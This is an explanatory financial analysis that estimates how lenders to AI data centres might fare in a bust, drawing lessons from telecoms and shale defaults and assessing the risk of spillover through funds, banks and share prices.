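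| | Default rate, all junk bonds | Telecoms' share of defaulted debt | Price of defaulted telecoms bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9.8% | 55% | 16.1 cents |
| 2002 | 12.8% | 52% | 16.6 cents |

Telecoms pulled the average recovery rate for the whole market down sharply. The rating agency Fitch found an average of 22% for 2002, but 34% without telecoms (PLANSPONSOR). Altman and Bana's figures imply about 35% without telecoms.

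European bondholders fared even worse. Altman and Bana report that 40.5% of European junk bonds defaulted in 2002, and telecoms accounted for well over 90% of those defaults. The year before, Fitch had found that bondholders recovered an average of 6 cents on the dollar from defaulted European bonds and 36 cents from American ones (ThinkAdvisor's *Fitch Predicts 10% Default Rate On Euro Junk Bonds*, 2001). One likely reason is that holding companies had issued many of the European bonds, so banks that had lent to the operating companies were paid first.

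Prices just after default can be well below what creditors eventually receive. WorldCom's bonds fell to between 12 and 14 cents on the dollar. A buyer at 14 cents who received 35.7 cents when the company left bankruptcy as MCI 21 months later made a profit of 155%. Original lenders who sold at those prices missed that gain, which went to the buyers, often funds that specialise in distressed debt. One of these, MatlinPatterson, expected to own 17% of the new company.

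Altman and Bana also found that recovery rates fall when many borrowers default at once. Their preferred equation, based on 1982–2002, is:

recovery rate = 0.0101 − 0.1114 × ln(default rate)

One study's model predicts a recovery rate of 40% when 3% of junk bonds default in a year, but only 24% when 12.8% do, close to the 25% observed in 2002. Each doubling of the default rate lowers the predicted recovery rate by about 8 percentage points. The study suggests that funds willing to buy defaulted bonds didn't have enough money to buy such a large supply. If many AI borrowers defaulted together, recoveries might therefore be lower than estimates based on a single failure.

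### When the fibre was finally used

If 2.7% of the fibre was in use in 2002 and traffic doubled every year, demand would have filled the rest in a little over five years, or in about nine years at 50% annual growth. In practice, some strands were never needed because better equipment kept increasing how much data each one could carry. Streaming video and cloud computing used much of the cheap capacity from the mid-2000s.

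Companies that bought networks after the crash had a much better chance of making money than those that built them. The Indian company VSNL agreed in 2004 to pay $130 million for Tyco's undersea network, which had cost around $3 billion. Level 3 bought Global Crossing in 2011 for about $3 billion including debt, five times its value in ST Telemedia's earlier deal, though Global Crossing had borrowed more in the meantime. Google and other internet companies got cheap bandwidth without having to lend to a carrier.

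### How big is the AI boom?

In November 2026 the European Central Bank compared the AI boom with the dotcom bubble and warned of an abrupt sell-off (Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble*, 2026). Van Nieuwerburgh compares the size of AI investment with earlier booms:

| Boom | Average yearly investment as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Railways, 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
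| Interstate highways, 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms, 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 2.8% |

The AI figure assumes that developers build all 200 gigawatts they might add by 2032, at $41 million per megawatt. If they built only the 35% of the pipeline that Bernstein considers credible, the figure would be about 1.0%, not much more than for telecoms.

The five largest technology companies are expected to put roughly $450 billion directly into AI infrastructure this year. That equals about 1.4% of US GDP, though some of the spending is abroad. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated in July 2025 that AI data-centre spending was about 1.2% of GDP, already above the telecoms peak but a fifth of the railway peak. His estimate implies a railway peak of about 6%. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of 2.4% is far lower, partly because it is an average over 25 years.

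AI is probably already a bigger boom than telecoms was, but its share of GDP doesn't determine how much lenders would lose. The interstate highways cost twice as much as the telecoms networks relative to GDP, but the government paid for most of them. The railways were financed more like telecoms. By 1894, court-appointed receivers controlled about a quarter of American track, though most of the trains kept running.

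### Why AI lenders could do better

Many telecoms borrowers had never made a profit and had no other business to fall back on. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft earn large profits from advertising, shopping and software, so they could keep paying their debts even if their AI investments failed.

Hyperscalers' own bonds make up about $520 billion of the $1.07 trillion of AI debt in Chicago Booth's estimate. If 40.5% of the rest defaulted, as European junk bonds did in 2002, and lenders recovered the telecoms average of 17.6%, they would lose about $182 billion, or 17% of all the debt. If the hyperscalers' bonds also defaulted at that rate, the total loss would be $355 billion. Even the $182 billion may be too high, because hyperscalers' leases support many of the other loans.

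AI lenders also have more collateral than WorldCom's bondholders did. In 2002, defaulted senior secured bonds typically traded at about 53 cents on the dollar, while senior unsecured bonds averaged about 22 cents, according to Altman and Bana. WorldCom's huge default lowered the unsecured average, so collateral isn't the only reason for the difference.

AI computing is also harder to overbuild. A carrier could lay hundreds of spare fibre strands in a trench at little extra cost, but each extra AI chip needs its own power, cooling and factory capacity. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that shortages of power and chips could make existing data centres more valuable by limiting future competition. Installed chips are mostly reported to be in use, whereas most of the fibre had never been used.

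That evidence of demand is less reassuring if the customers depend on investors' money. During the telecoms boom, carriers bought a lot of capacity from each other, and when funding ran out, many sellers lost customers as well as lenders. OpenAI and Anthropic have real users, but they have committed to buying far more computing than their current revenue could pay for.

### Why AI lenders could do worse

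Global Crossing's creditors ended up with shares in cables that could last for 25 years or more. If demand took six years to recover, the cables would still have 19 years of use left, whereas a lender that took over AI chips with a six-year life would hold chips with no useful life left.

WorldCom bondholders who waited 21 months benefited from a recovery in price. Over the same period, chips would lose 29% of their original cost if they last six years, or 58% if they last three. A similar recovery might therefore come too late for a loan secured on chips.

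Telecoms assets were less different from AI chips than they first appear, because carriers also spent heavily on lasers and routers that aged quickly. The low recoveries in telecoms already include losses on that equipment. But buyers of telecoms assets also got durable fibre and ducts that they could build on, whereas lenders against chips usually have no claim on the building or its power connection.

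WorldCom also shows the risk of relying on a strong borrower. Altman and Bana note that it defaulted within two months of losing its investment-grade rating, and argue that it failed because it lost credibility and could no longer refinance its debt. Of the bond issues that defaulted in 2002, 39% had been investment grade when first sold. Today's hyperscalers have much stronger finances than WorldCom did, but several have large lease commitments and guarantees that don't yet count as debt.

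AI lenders as a group would probably recover more than telecoms lenders did, mainly because so much of the debt depends on profitable hyperscalers. The exceptions would be lenders to neoclouds or project companies whose customers rely on new investment to pay their bills. If those customers stopped paying and no richer company had guaranteed the debt, the lenders could recover less than Global Crossing's banks did, especially if it took them 22 months to seize and sell the chips.

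## What happened to creditors after the shale bust?

Banks that lent against oil and gas reserves recovered most of their money from the first companies to fail in the shale bust of 2014–2016, while bondholders lost nearly all of theirs. Lenders gave many weak producers more time, but some of those producers failed in 2020, when the banks faced losses too. US oil output later set new records, but the oil came from new wells that required further funding. Chips resemble wells because their owners must keep replacing them, but a lender has less reason to wait for chip prices to recover than for oil prices.

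### Drilling to stand still

Shale holds oil and gas so tightly that producers have to crack the rock to get them out. The oil flows quickly at first and then much more slowly. A typical new well in the Midland area of Texas produces about 730 barrels a day in its first full month and about 200 by the end of its first year, according to the American Petroleum Institute's *Continued investment is needed to maintain or grow Permian production*. Hart Energy reports that whole shale fields, which include older wells, lose 40–50% of their output in a year without new drilling, compared with about 15% for other fields.

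The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Rapid declines from horizontal wells require more drilling to sustain production* (2025) reports that wells in the mainland states produced 11.0 million barrels a day in December 2023, and that the same wells produced only 6.7 million a year later. Companies brought more than 15,000 new wells into production during 2024, about 11,700 of them horizontal, but total output rose by just 2%. At $7 million each, a typical figure from the mid-2010s, the horizontal wells would have cost about $82 billion.

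Shale producers paid for much of their drilling with debt. *Reserve Base Lending and the Outlook for Shale Oil and Gas Finance* (Azar, 2017) combines the accounts of 63 North American producers. Their net debt reached more than $175 billion in 2014, about 1.1 times their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. In 2015 their debt rose only slightly, to nearly $200 billion, but earnings fell from $160 billion to $70 billion. This raised debt to almost three times earnings, mostly because the oil price had fallen.

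### A credit line that shrinks with the oil price

Small and medium-sized producers relied on reserve-based loans, which are bank credit lines secured on oil and gas still in the ground. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Oil and Gas Exploration and Production Lending* (2018), a handbook for US bank examiners, explains how banks set the limit:

credit limit = advance rate × total of (risk factor × present value of each type of reserve)

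The risk factor is 100% for wells with a steady record of production, but only 25–50% for proved reserves that haven't been drilled. The advance rate is usually 50–65%. With a 50% risk factor on undrilled reserves and a 60% advance rate, a producer with $1 billion of producing wells and $400 million of undrilled reserves would have $1.2 billion of collateral and could borrow $720 million.

Banks normally recalculate the limit every six months. If the borrower has drawn more than the new limit, it has 30 days to repay the excess or pledge more collateral. Otherwise the bank may let it repay the excess in equal instalments over six months.

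A fall in the oil price can reduce the limit by a larger percentage, because the cost of running a well doesn't fall as much. Freeman (2017), in *Billions of dollars of bad oil and gas loans*, calculated what should have happened to a hypothetical company modelled on a real one:

| Autumn review | Oil price the bank assumes | Credit limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $80 | $2.01 billion |
| 2015 | $45 | $0.93 billion |
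| 2016 | $49 | $1.01 billion |

The price fell by 44% in the first year and the company's borrowing limit fell by 54%, even though the company had drilled 24 new wells. If it had borrowed $1.5 billion, it would have had to repay $570 million of that over six months, or $95 million a month, just as its income collapsed.

Fortune (2016) reports that banks cut Clayton Williams Energy's credit line from $450 million to $100 million. The company borrowed the difference from the investment firm Ares, which charged triple the banks' rate.

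### Two busts in six years

The first bust followed a surge in supply, and the second came when the pandemic cut demand during a price war between producing countries.

| | 2014–2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| US oil price per barrel | Above $90 to about $30 | $61 to briefly below zero |
| Active rigs in the main shale regions | 1,309 to about 330 | Low of 220 in August |
| Producers filing for bankruptcy | 70 in 2016, the peak year | 46 |
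| Their debt | $56.8 billion in 2016 | About $53 billion |

The rig counts come from the U.S. Energy Information Administration and FTI Consulting's *Can $50+ Oil Prices Turn Around the Energy Sector?* (2021). They are the best quick measure of investment because a company cuts most of its spending as soon as it stops drilling. By December 2015 the rig count had fallen 64%, but output was only 8% below its March peak.

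The law firm Haynes Boone counted 274 bankruptcies among producers and 330 among service and pipeline companies from 2015 to 2021, according to its final tally, reported in *5 U.S. Oil Patch Firms See Bankruptcy Fears Turn Into Merger Mania*. Haynes Boone (2022) puts their combined debt at more than $321 billion. Producers owed about $175 billion of that by the end of 2020, according to the Oil & Gas Journal. The totals count some debts more than once because some companies, such as Ultra Petroleum, went bankrupt twice.

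The companies that failed in 2020 were larger on average, with about $1.2 billion of debt each, compared with $0.8 billion in 2016. Midstream Business explains that the largest producers had survived the first bust by selling assets or restructuring their debts.

### Who got their money back

Moody's studied 15 producers that filed for bankruptcy in 2015. Energy Voice and BIIA report these average recovery rates:

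| | Failed in 2015 | Earlier failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve-based loans | 81% | 98% |
| High-yield bonds | 6% | 30% |
| All debt | 21% | 59% |

Shale bondholders recovered 6 cents on the dollar, less than the 17.6 cents for telecoms bonds, though the telecoms figure is a market price just after default. The banks did much better because they had the first claim on the oil and gas reserves and had lent only part of what the reserves were worth.

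Unsecured lenders absorbed much of the loss. Tang, Wilkinson and colleagues (2022) at S&P Global Ratings found that unsecured debt made up an average of 41% of what bankrupt oil and gas companies owed. First-lien lenders, who have the first claim on collateral apart from any reserve-based loan, recovered an average of 86%. But they recovered only 39% from EP Energy and 21% from California Resources, which both left bankruptcy in late 2020.

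Secured lenders also held a larger share of the debt by then. They supplied 46% of the debt of the producers that failed in 2020, up from 35% in 2016, according to the Oil & Gas Journal. If a company is worth 40% of what it owes and 35% of its debt is secured, the secured lenders recover everything and the unsecured lenders get about 8%. If 46% is secured, the secured lenders recover 87% and the unsecured lenders get nothing. Law360 reported that banks with reserve-based loans faced losses in 2020 after losing relatively little in the earlier bankruptcies.

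### Chesapeake: the bank repaid, the bondholders nearly wiped out

Chesapeake Energy, once the second-largest US gas producer, filed for bankruptcy in June 2020 with about $9.1 billion of debt and emerged in February 2021 with $1.27 billion of debt. The Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Chesapeake Energy Emerges from Bankruptcy* reports that about $7.8 billion of debt became shares. The creditors who received shares instead of repayment had lent about $7.2 billion, so the $7.8 billion probably includes bank debt that Chesapeake repaid with $600 million from selling new shares.

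The table values the new shares at $51.50, their price in May 2021, and leaves out warrants.

| | Debt | Received | Value of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank credit line | $1.9 billion | Cash and new loans | Repaid in full |
| First-lien term loan | $1.5 billion | 23.0 million shares | $1.19 billion (79%) |
| Second-lien bonds | $2.3 billion | 3.6 million shares and warrants | $0.19 billion (8%) |
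| Unsecured bonds and other claims | At least $3.3 billion | 3.6 million shares and warrants | $0.19 billion (under 6%) |
| Old shareholders | | Nothing | Nothing |

The warrants would have raised the second-lien bondholders' recovery to about a third and the unsecured creditors' to at most 9%.

The largest gains went to investors who put in new money. Secured lenders could buy 62.9 million of the new shares for $600 million, or about $9.54 each. At $51.50 each, those shares were worth $3.2 billion. Hart Energy notes that the investors took a real risk, because they committed to the deal in spring 2020, when energy prices were collapsing. Lenders who couldn't or wouldn't invest more missed most of the recovery.

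Unsecured creditors argued that Chesapeake was undervaluing its undeveloped land, according to World Oil's *Chesapeake exits bankruptcy as CEO Lawler sees ‘new era’ for shale*. The judge valued the company at $5.13 billion, hundreds of millions more than Chesapeake's own estimate. That still wasn't enough to help them, because repaying the bank and the term loan would have left $1.7 billion for second-lien bondholders with claims of $2.3 billion.

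The unsecured creditors also wanted to challenge the collateral that Chesapeake had given the term lenders and second-lien bondholders in a debt exchange in December 2019 (Davis Polk). If they had succeeded completely, all three groups would have shared about $3.2 billion, and each would have recovered roughly 45% of what it was owed. The judge rejected their objections after a 13-day trial.

The new owners got a much stronger company. Besides the debt reduction, Chesapeake cut $1.7 billion from its gas processing and pipeline costs. In its first results after bankruptcy, it reported a quarterly profit of $295 million and announced a dividend, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Chesapeake Energy Posts Profit after Bankruptcy Exit, Declares Dividend*.

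### Why output recovered and the first investors didn't

US oil production fell from 9.4 million barrels a day in 2015 to 8.9 million in 2016, then reached a record 13.8 million by August 2025 (*Oil producers need to step up drilling to sustain output, EIA says*). Bankruptcy changed who owned the wells but didn't shut most of them down.

The original investors had paid for wells that produced much of their oil while prices were low. The Midland well above would have earned about $65,700 a day in its first month with oil at $90. A year later, producing 200 barrels a day with oil at $45, it would have earned $9,000 a day. Even if the price then doubled, it would have earned less than a third of the original amount.

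Later investors also spent less to produce each barrel. Azar reports that the average break-even price for a shale well fell from $80 a barrel in 2013 to $35 in 2016, as companies drilled more efficiently and cut costs. Lower costs helped anyone drilling a new well but couldn't reduce what the first investors had already spent. Producers had written off more than $160 billion of assets by 2016.

The bankrupt companies contributed little to the recovery at first. S&P Global (2020) looked at six producers that had left bankruptcy in the previous five years and found that only Halcón had increased its output afterwards. As in telecoms, the industry recovered without repaying the investors who had financed its first expansion. If customers eventually fill today's data centres, many of the chips inside may be new and have different owners.

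### Did extra time reduce the losses?

Lenders were often reluctant to enforce the rules of reserve-based loans. In October 2015 an analyst called the cuts in credit lines "surprisingly gentle", according to Fort Worth Business Press' *Shale borrowers buy time as banks go easy on credit line cuts*. The producer SandRidge kept its full $500 million limit and went bankrupt the following year.

Loan terms caused some of the delay. According to ABF Journal, lenders tested many loan conditions against the previous 12 months' results, so the first tests included only one quarter of low prices. Many producers had also used hedges to fix the price of future sales, which supported their income until the hedges expired.

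Banks also relaxed the terms of their loans. In April 2016, Chesapeake's lenders left its $4 billion borrowing limit in place and postponed the next review until June 2017. They also suspended one limit on the company's debt and lowered the minimum ratio of its earnings to its interest bill from 1.1 to 0.65. Freeman argues that lenders did this because foreclosing would have meant huge losses and most could not run oilfields.

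There is good evidence that some of these losses were only postponed. According to Moody's, fewer than half of the producers that negotiated debt exchanges in 2015 to avoid bankruptcy succeeded. Of the 16 oil and gas companies counted as defaulting in 2020 by the second quarter, about six (38%) had defaulted before (Hart Energy). Rob Johnson of the investment firm EIG said that banks had "engineered a soft landing" in 2015 and 2016, and that some of the companies they had helped were now producing greater losses (Hart Energy, 2020).

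But waiting helped some borrowers. Clayton Williams survived on its expensive loan from Ares, and Noble Energy agreed to buy the company for $2.7 billion in January 2017. Oil had climbed back to $61 by the start of 2020, before the pandemic brought the price down again. Banks would probably have recovered less if they had seized and sold hundreds of oilfields in early 2016, when oil was near $30.

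Giving borrowers more time also shifted losses between lenders. North American oil and gas companies issued $250 billion of new debt between January 2015 and September 2018, according to Moody's. A bank could use the delay to be repaid while a new bondholder took on the risk, so the extension could benefit the bank even if the company later failed and lenders as a whole lost more.

No study here compares similar producers that did and didn't get extra time to repay, so the overall effect is uncertain. Extensions probably reduced losses at companies that had good reserves but were temporarily short of cash, and postponed or increased losses at companies that had borrowed too much.

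Banks were stricter in 2020, but less so than many had feared. UGcenter reported forecasts of 25–50% cuts in credit lines, but S&P later found that the average limit for junk-rated producers fell by 23% (Bloomberg's *Junk-Rated Energy Companies Face Cash Crunch as Borrowing Cut*).

### How far are chips like wells?

Wells and chips both earn most of their money early, and both industries have to keep spending to maintain their income. A well earns less over time because it produces less oil each year, while a chip can do the same amount of computing but earns less for it when better chips arrive. A company that stops buying chips keeps its computing capacity at first, so its income would fall more slowly than a shale company's after an investment stop, provided its customers stayed.

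Oil is easier to sell than computing. It has a world price, and a producer can nearly always find a buyer for another barrel. A chip owner has to find a customer who needs that type of chip in that location, and even measures of H100 rents differ by almost a third.

Shale producers could also protect themselves with hedges. A lawyer quoted in a 2020 Hart Energy article had seen companies whose hedges were worth 150% of their credit limit. The nearest equivalent for a chip owner is a take-or-pay contract, which helps only if the customer can pay.

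The number of borrowers matters too. The 46 producers that failed in 2020 had about $53 billion of debt between them, while CoreWeave alone owes about $42.7 billion. A bank could sell one small oilfield without much effect on the price of others, but if CoreWeave's lenders all sold its chips at once, they could push down the price of used chips.

The strongest argument against chip lenders copying shale lenders is that chips lose value faster than undrilled land. Oil left in the ground is still there when prices recover, and a new owner may be able to extract it more cheaply. Chip lenders usually have no claim on a similarly lasting asset, because the building and its power connection secure someone else's loan.

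In the earlier example of a loan for $1 billion of chips, the customer left after two years with $540 million of debt remaining. If the chips would sell for $350 million now and 25% less in a year, waiting a year to sell costs the lenders $88 million. Running the chips costs another $80 million. To break even before interest, the lenders need at least $168 million of rent during the year, or 48% of what the original customer paid. If the resale price halves instead, they need $255 million, or 73%.

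Giving a chip borrower more time can therefore make sense if the chips are already earning enough rent and the lenders receive most of it. It makes much less sense if the chips are idle and everyone is waiting for prices to rise. A lender who then added unpaid interest to the debt would be repeating the riskiest kind of shale extension, with collateral that loses value faster.

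## Could the losses spread through the financial system?

If investment stopped abruptly, losses could spread well beyond data-centre lenders, mainly through investment funds and falling share prices. A banking crisis like that of 2008 looks unlikely at the current level of AI debt, because the funds' investors would lose money before the banks did. But regulators can't measure all the links between funds and banks, and the debt is still growing.

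### Who holds the claims in the end

The bank figure in the table is a Federal Reserve estimate reported in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The bond and private-credit figures are Chicago Booth's. The household figure comes from *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, a paper from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank.

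| Holder | Main claims | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Largest US banks | Loans to technology firms, developers, project companies, private-credit funds and utilities | Close to $1 trillion |
| Bond funds, insurers and pension funds | Hyperscalers' own bonds | About $520 billion, split unknown |
| Private-credit funds | Loans negotiated directly with borrowers | About $200 billion |
| Life insurers | Senior private debt and asset-backed securities | No AI total |
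| Pension plans and endowments | Stakes in private-credit funds | No AI total |
| US households | Shares in all companies, including technology | About $40 trillion |

These figures overlap. Suppose a private-credit fund raises $600 million from pension plans, borrows $400 million from a bank and lends the whole $1 billion to a data-centre company. The company owes $1 billion, but the pension plans, the bank and the fund report $2 billion of claims between them.

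The banks' $1 trillion is also a very broad category that includes lending to large technology firms and to utilities involved in advanced computing. Many of these borrowers could repay their loans without any income from AI. If the banks lost 2% of the total, they would lose $20 billion, about a third of what JPMorgan Chase alone earned in 2024.

Many savers lend to AI companies without choosing to. The business school IESE puts AI-related debt at about 15% of the US investment-grade bond market, so someone with $10,000 in a fund that tracks this market has lent about $1,500 to AI borrowers. European savers are exposed mostly through shares. Colliander (2026) reports in *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* that US technology and AI companies make up 16–26% of the shares held by investment funds, insurers and pension funds in the euro area.

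Regulators know much less about private lending. According to Chicago Booth, chipmakers' support for their customers is impossible to measure reliably. In August, *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (Gomes, 2026) argued that the Federal Reserve needed better data on where the debt and the final exposures lie. The Fed's November report estimated the banks' exposure but still had no reliable total for private credit. Official figures for big technology companies' off-balance-sheet commitments also differ, with the European Central Bank (ECB) putting them at more than $4 trillion and the Fed at more than $3 trillion.

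### A spending cut can be enough

Investors could lose money even if every tenant kept paying. Schmedders argues that a big customer could hurt several investments at once just by cutting its spending plans.

Suppose a hyperscaler announces that it will halve its spending next year but honour every lease. Chipmakers' shares fall because investors expect lower sales. Neoclouds' bonds fall because the hyperscaler is less likely to renew its contracts with them. Developers who expected it to be their next tenant can't get construction loans. Appraisers then lower the value of finished data centres, so an owner whose loan is due may be unable to refinance and could default.

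An investor who seemed well diversified could lose money on all of these. The example below is a pension fund with $10 billion of assets, of which $1.4 billion depends on AI.

| Holding | Value | Assumed fall | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology shares | $1,000 million | 30% | $300 million |
| Hyperscaler bonds | $200 million | 8% | $16 million |
| Data-centre fund | $100 million | 40% | $40 million |
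| Private-credit fund | $100 million | 15% | $15 million |
| Total | $1,400 million | | $371 million |

The fund loses 3.7% of its assets, and about four fifths of the loss comes from shares. It can still pay its pensions, but it will probably be slower to invest in the next data centre.

A milder version of this has already happened. Schmedders reports that companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion in market value between June and mid-November. CoreWeave's bonds also fell sharply, but the company kept paying its debts and found new lenders for its chips. So even a very large fall in share prices doesn't have to stop lending, at least while the biggest customers keep spending.

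### Funds that have to sell

A fund that has borrowed to buy shares may have to sell them when prices fall. Suppose a hedge fund has $10 billion of its investors' money, borrows $20 billion and buys $30 billion of AI shares. If the shares fall by 20%, they are worth $24 billion and the investors' stake drops to $4 billion. If its lenders won't let it hold shares worth more than three times that stake, it can keep only $12 billion of shares and must sell the other $12 billion. Those sales push prices down further, which may force other funds to sell.

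Something like this nearly destroyed the American hedge fund Situational Awareness in July. Its assets fell from about $45 billion to $10 billion after its leveraged bets on AI went wrong, according to Colliander. The wider system withstood this, but many other funds have also borrowed heavily. 樊 reports that the Fed found hedge funds' borrowing was at its highest level since the data began in 2013.

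Private loans are harder to sell, so a fund that holds them may limit withdrawals when investors want their money back. If investors ask for 15% of a fund's money and the fund pays out only 5% a quarter, each gets a third of what they asked for. Those who need the rest have to sell something else, probably government bonds or shares in good companies. These sales can lower the prices of assets that have nothing to do with AI.

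Business development companies, which lend to smaller firms and take money from ordinary investors, are among the funds already limiting withdrawals. In May the Fed judged that further withdrawals posed limited risk to financial stability, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2026). Most private-credit funds don't face such withdrawals because they lock up investors' money for around four to eight years, as Aldasoro and colleagues point out.

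### How a loss reaches a bank

The fund in the first example had $600 million from pension plans and $400 million from a bank. If its loans lose 30% of their value, the pension plans lose $300 million, half of what they invested, and the bank loses nothing. The bank loses money only if the loans lose more than 60% of their value. A 70% fall would cost it $100 million, a quarter of what it lent.

Losses that large are unlikely at a typical fund. Aldasoro and colleagues found that about 20% of private-credit funds lend to AI-related firms, and that these loans make up about 5% of the average fund's lending. If that average includes funds with no AI loans, the funds that lend to AI firms have an average of about 25% of their money in such loans. If those loans lost half their value, a fund with that share would lose about 12.5% of its assets. A fund that lends only to data centres could lose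 far more.

Banks also provide funding lines to the companies that own AI projects, according to the March 2026 *Quarterly Review* of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). A borrower may draw on such a line when nobody else will lend, so the bank has to lend more just as the borrower becomes riskier. Banks in the euro area also increasingly get funding from investment funds and other non-banks, which may withdraw it when they need cash themselves.

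Banks' links to private-equity and private-credit firms were fairly small in mid-2025. Continuum Economics cites an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that banks had lent these firms $497 billion, and Continuum didn't consider this a major problem for the world's banks. That is the latest figure it gives, and AI borrowing has grown a great deal since then.

### Downgrades and frightened lenders

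A downgrade can multiply the capital an insurer needs for a bond. Under the standard US charges, a life insurer needs roughly $7 million of capital for $1 billion of bonds rated A+, the original rating of the Hyperion debt. If a rating agency cut the bonds to BB+, the highest junk grade, the insurer would need about $32 million, before adjustments for tax and diversification. It could afford that for one bond. But a downgrade of Meta could affect the bonds of several projects at once, and insurers might sell them all to avoid holding junk.

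Lenders who have lost money on AI may then turn down sound borrowers with no connection to it, such as factory owners. AI companies accounted for about 31% of this year's investment-grade bond sales by non-financial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023, so the investors who buy AI debt also supply much of the money for other industries.

Private-credit funds had also lent more than $500 billion to software companies by the end of 2025, according to Chicago Booth. These loans could partly protect a fund against an AI bust, because software companies would face less competition if AI disappointed. But if AI became very cheap, software loans and data-centre loans could both go bad, because customers might replace their software with AI while paying too little for it to support the data centres.

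### What the official tests found

| Source | What it examined | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, January 2026 | Private loans to AI firms, and six earlier investment booms | Financial risks "appear moderate" |
| ECB, May 2026 | A simulated severe shock to global private credit | Pension funds lose 5–6% of their assets, insurers about 4%; banks lose at most 1.3% of their capital |
| ECB, November 2026 | Holdings and links between markets | Banks' direct exposure isn't material, but funds are vulnerable |
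| Federal Reserve, November 2026 | Debt, bank exposures and a survey of market contacts | Banks are sound, and AI is the risk that contacts named most often |
| Chicago Booth, 2026 | A simulated severe fall in the value of AI companies | Shares lose $10–14 trillion, lenders lose $60–140 billion |

In the ECB's May test, described in Asia Business Daily's *AI Investment Boom Could Heighten Financial Risks in the Eurozone*, banks would lose little because their loans to private-credit funds are fairly small and rank ahead of the investors' money. Pension funds and insurers would do worse because the shock spreads to their other assets, which FT中文网's *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system* lists as leveraged loans, high-yield bonds and shares. The test covered private credit in general, so it doesn't show what an AI bust alone would cost.

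The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in November. It doesn't consider banks' direct exposure to AI to be material, but warns that losses could reach them through their links with non-banks. Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, wrote to members of the European Parliament that falling share prices and market contagion would probably be the main channels to the euro area, because its investors still hold little AI debt. She added that analysts expect earnings per share at large US technology companies to grow by about 45% a year for three to five years, which would triple them in three years. Share prices could therefore fall a long way even if profits kept rising.

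Chicago Booth estimates that lenders would lose 6–13% of the $1.07 trillion of AI debt it counts. The example based on the telecoms bust gave a higher figure, $182 billion. Chicago Booth expects private-credit funds and specialist AI lenders to take the first losses, and their investors, mostly pension plans and endowments, to bear them in the end.

It also predicts that the losses will appear slowly, through failed refinancings, delayed projects and lower valuations. Private lenders seldom depend on money that depositors or other lenders can withdraw overnight, so they have time to negotiate. This makes a panic less likely, though a fund's investors may not learn of the losses for months.

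The Fed has warned about the guarantees and share stakes through which large technology companies support smaller firms. 信報財經新聞's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險* reports that the Fed also thinks these companies may be able to absorb the smaller firms' losses, which would limit the damage to the rest of the financial system.

Tobias Adrian of the IMF is more worried. At an ECB conference in Portugal, he said that "there's leverage by the borrowers and there's leverage by the investors", according to ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount*. A data centre's owner may borrow 75% of its cost from a fund that has itself borrowed from a bank, so a small fall in the data centre's income can cause a large loss for the fund's investors.

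Slok (2026), chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, considers the hyperscalers' bonds financially sound but worries more about whether investors can absorb so many of them. Apollo earns money by arranging AI debt, but others also report that the market is struggling to absorb these bonds. The ECB found that hyperscalers pay more to borrow than other companies with the same credit rating, especially on long-term bonds, and suggested that investors may consider the ratings too generous.

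In December 2025, the Bank of England began a test of private markets, asking banks and private investment firms how they would react to a severe global downturn. It planned to publish the results in early 2027. The answers could show whether the firms all expect to sell to the same buyers, which a study of one institution at a time would miss.

### Did AI supply nearly all of America's growth?

Economists disagree about how much the US economy depends on building data centres. Van Nieuwerburgh found that AI infrastructure was driving nearly all US growth by late 2025, Columbia Business School reports. "We’d basically be in a recession right now without data centers," he said. If he is right, an abrupt stop would severely damage the US economy. But the economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by only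 about 0.3%.

Imports explain much of the difference:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

When a company buys a $30,000 chip made in Taiwan, investment rises by $30,000 and so do imports, so US GDP doesn't change. Suppose GDP grows by $600 billion in a year while data-centre spending rises by $500 billion, of which $375 billion pays for imported equipment. Data-centre spending appears to account for 83% of the growth, but only 21% after subtracting the imports.

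This roughly matches Furman's estimate. Direct AI spending by the five largest technology companies is about 1.4% of US GDP this year. If three quarters of it went on imports, the remaining 0.35% would be close to Furman's 0.3%. Aldasoro and colleagues found that data centres and chip factories added an average of 0.4 percentage points to yearly growth over three years, but they warn that imports may make this figure too high.

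The two claims also measure different things, since Van Nieuwerburgh describes AI's share of growth over a short period and Furman estimates how much larger the economy is now. Without the boom, some of the electricians and builders would have found other work. EPI found that AI-related investment added only about 0.35 percentage points more to growth than usual in the first half of 2025, before subtracting imports. It rejected the idea that AI alone had kept the country out of recession, but thought this could become true later.

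A stop would also hurt the United States less because data centres use imported chips, so much of the effect would fall on chip-producing countries such as Taiwan and South Korea. The American builders, electricians and equipment makers who work on data centres would still lose orders quickly.

### What falling share prices would do

People tend to spend more when share prices rise and less when share prices fall. Furman estimates that data-centre construction and the stock-market boom have together raised US GDP by about 0.6%. Higher share prices would account for about half of that, or 0.3% of GDP.

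EPI considered a larger fall, in which share prices drop from 40 times earnings to 30. Households would lose a quarter of their $40 trillion of shares, or $10 trillion. A common estimate is that they spend about two cents less for each dollar they lose:

$10 trillion × 0.02 = $200 billion, or about 0.65% of GDP

Adding the 0.3% from construction brings the total to nearly 1% of GDP. The top of Chicago Booth's range is a $14 trillion fall in share values. If American households owned all the shares, that would cut spending by $280 billion and raise the total to about 1.2% of GDP. That could push a weak economy into recession, especially if banks and funds also cut their lending. For comparison, US GDP fell by about 4% in the recession of 2007–2009.

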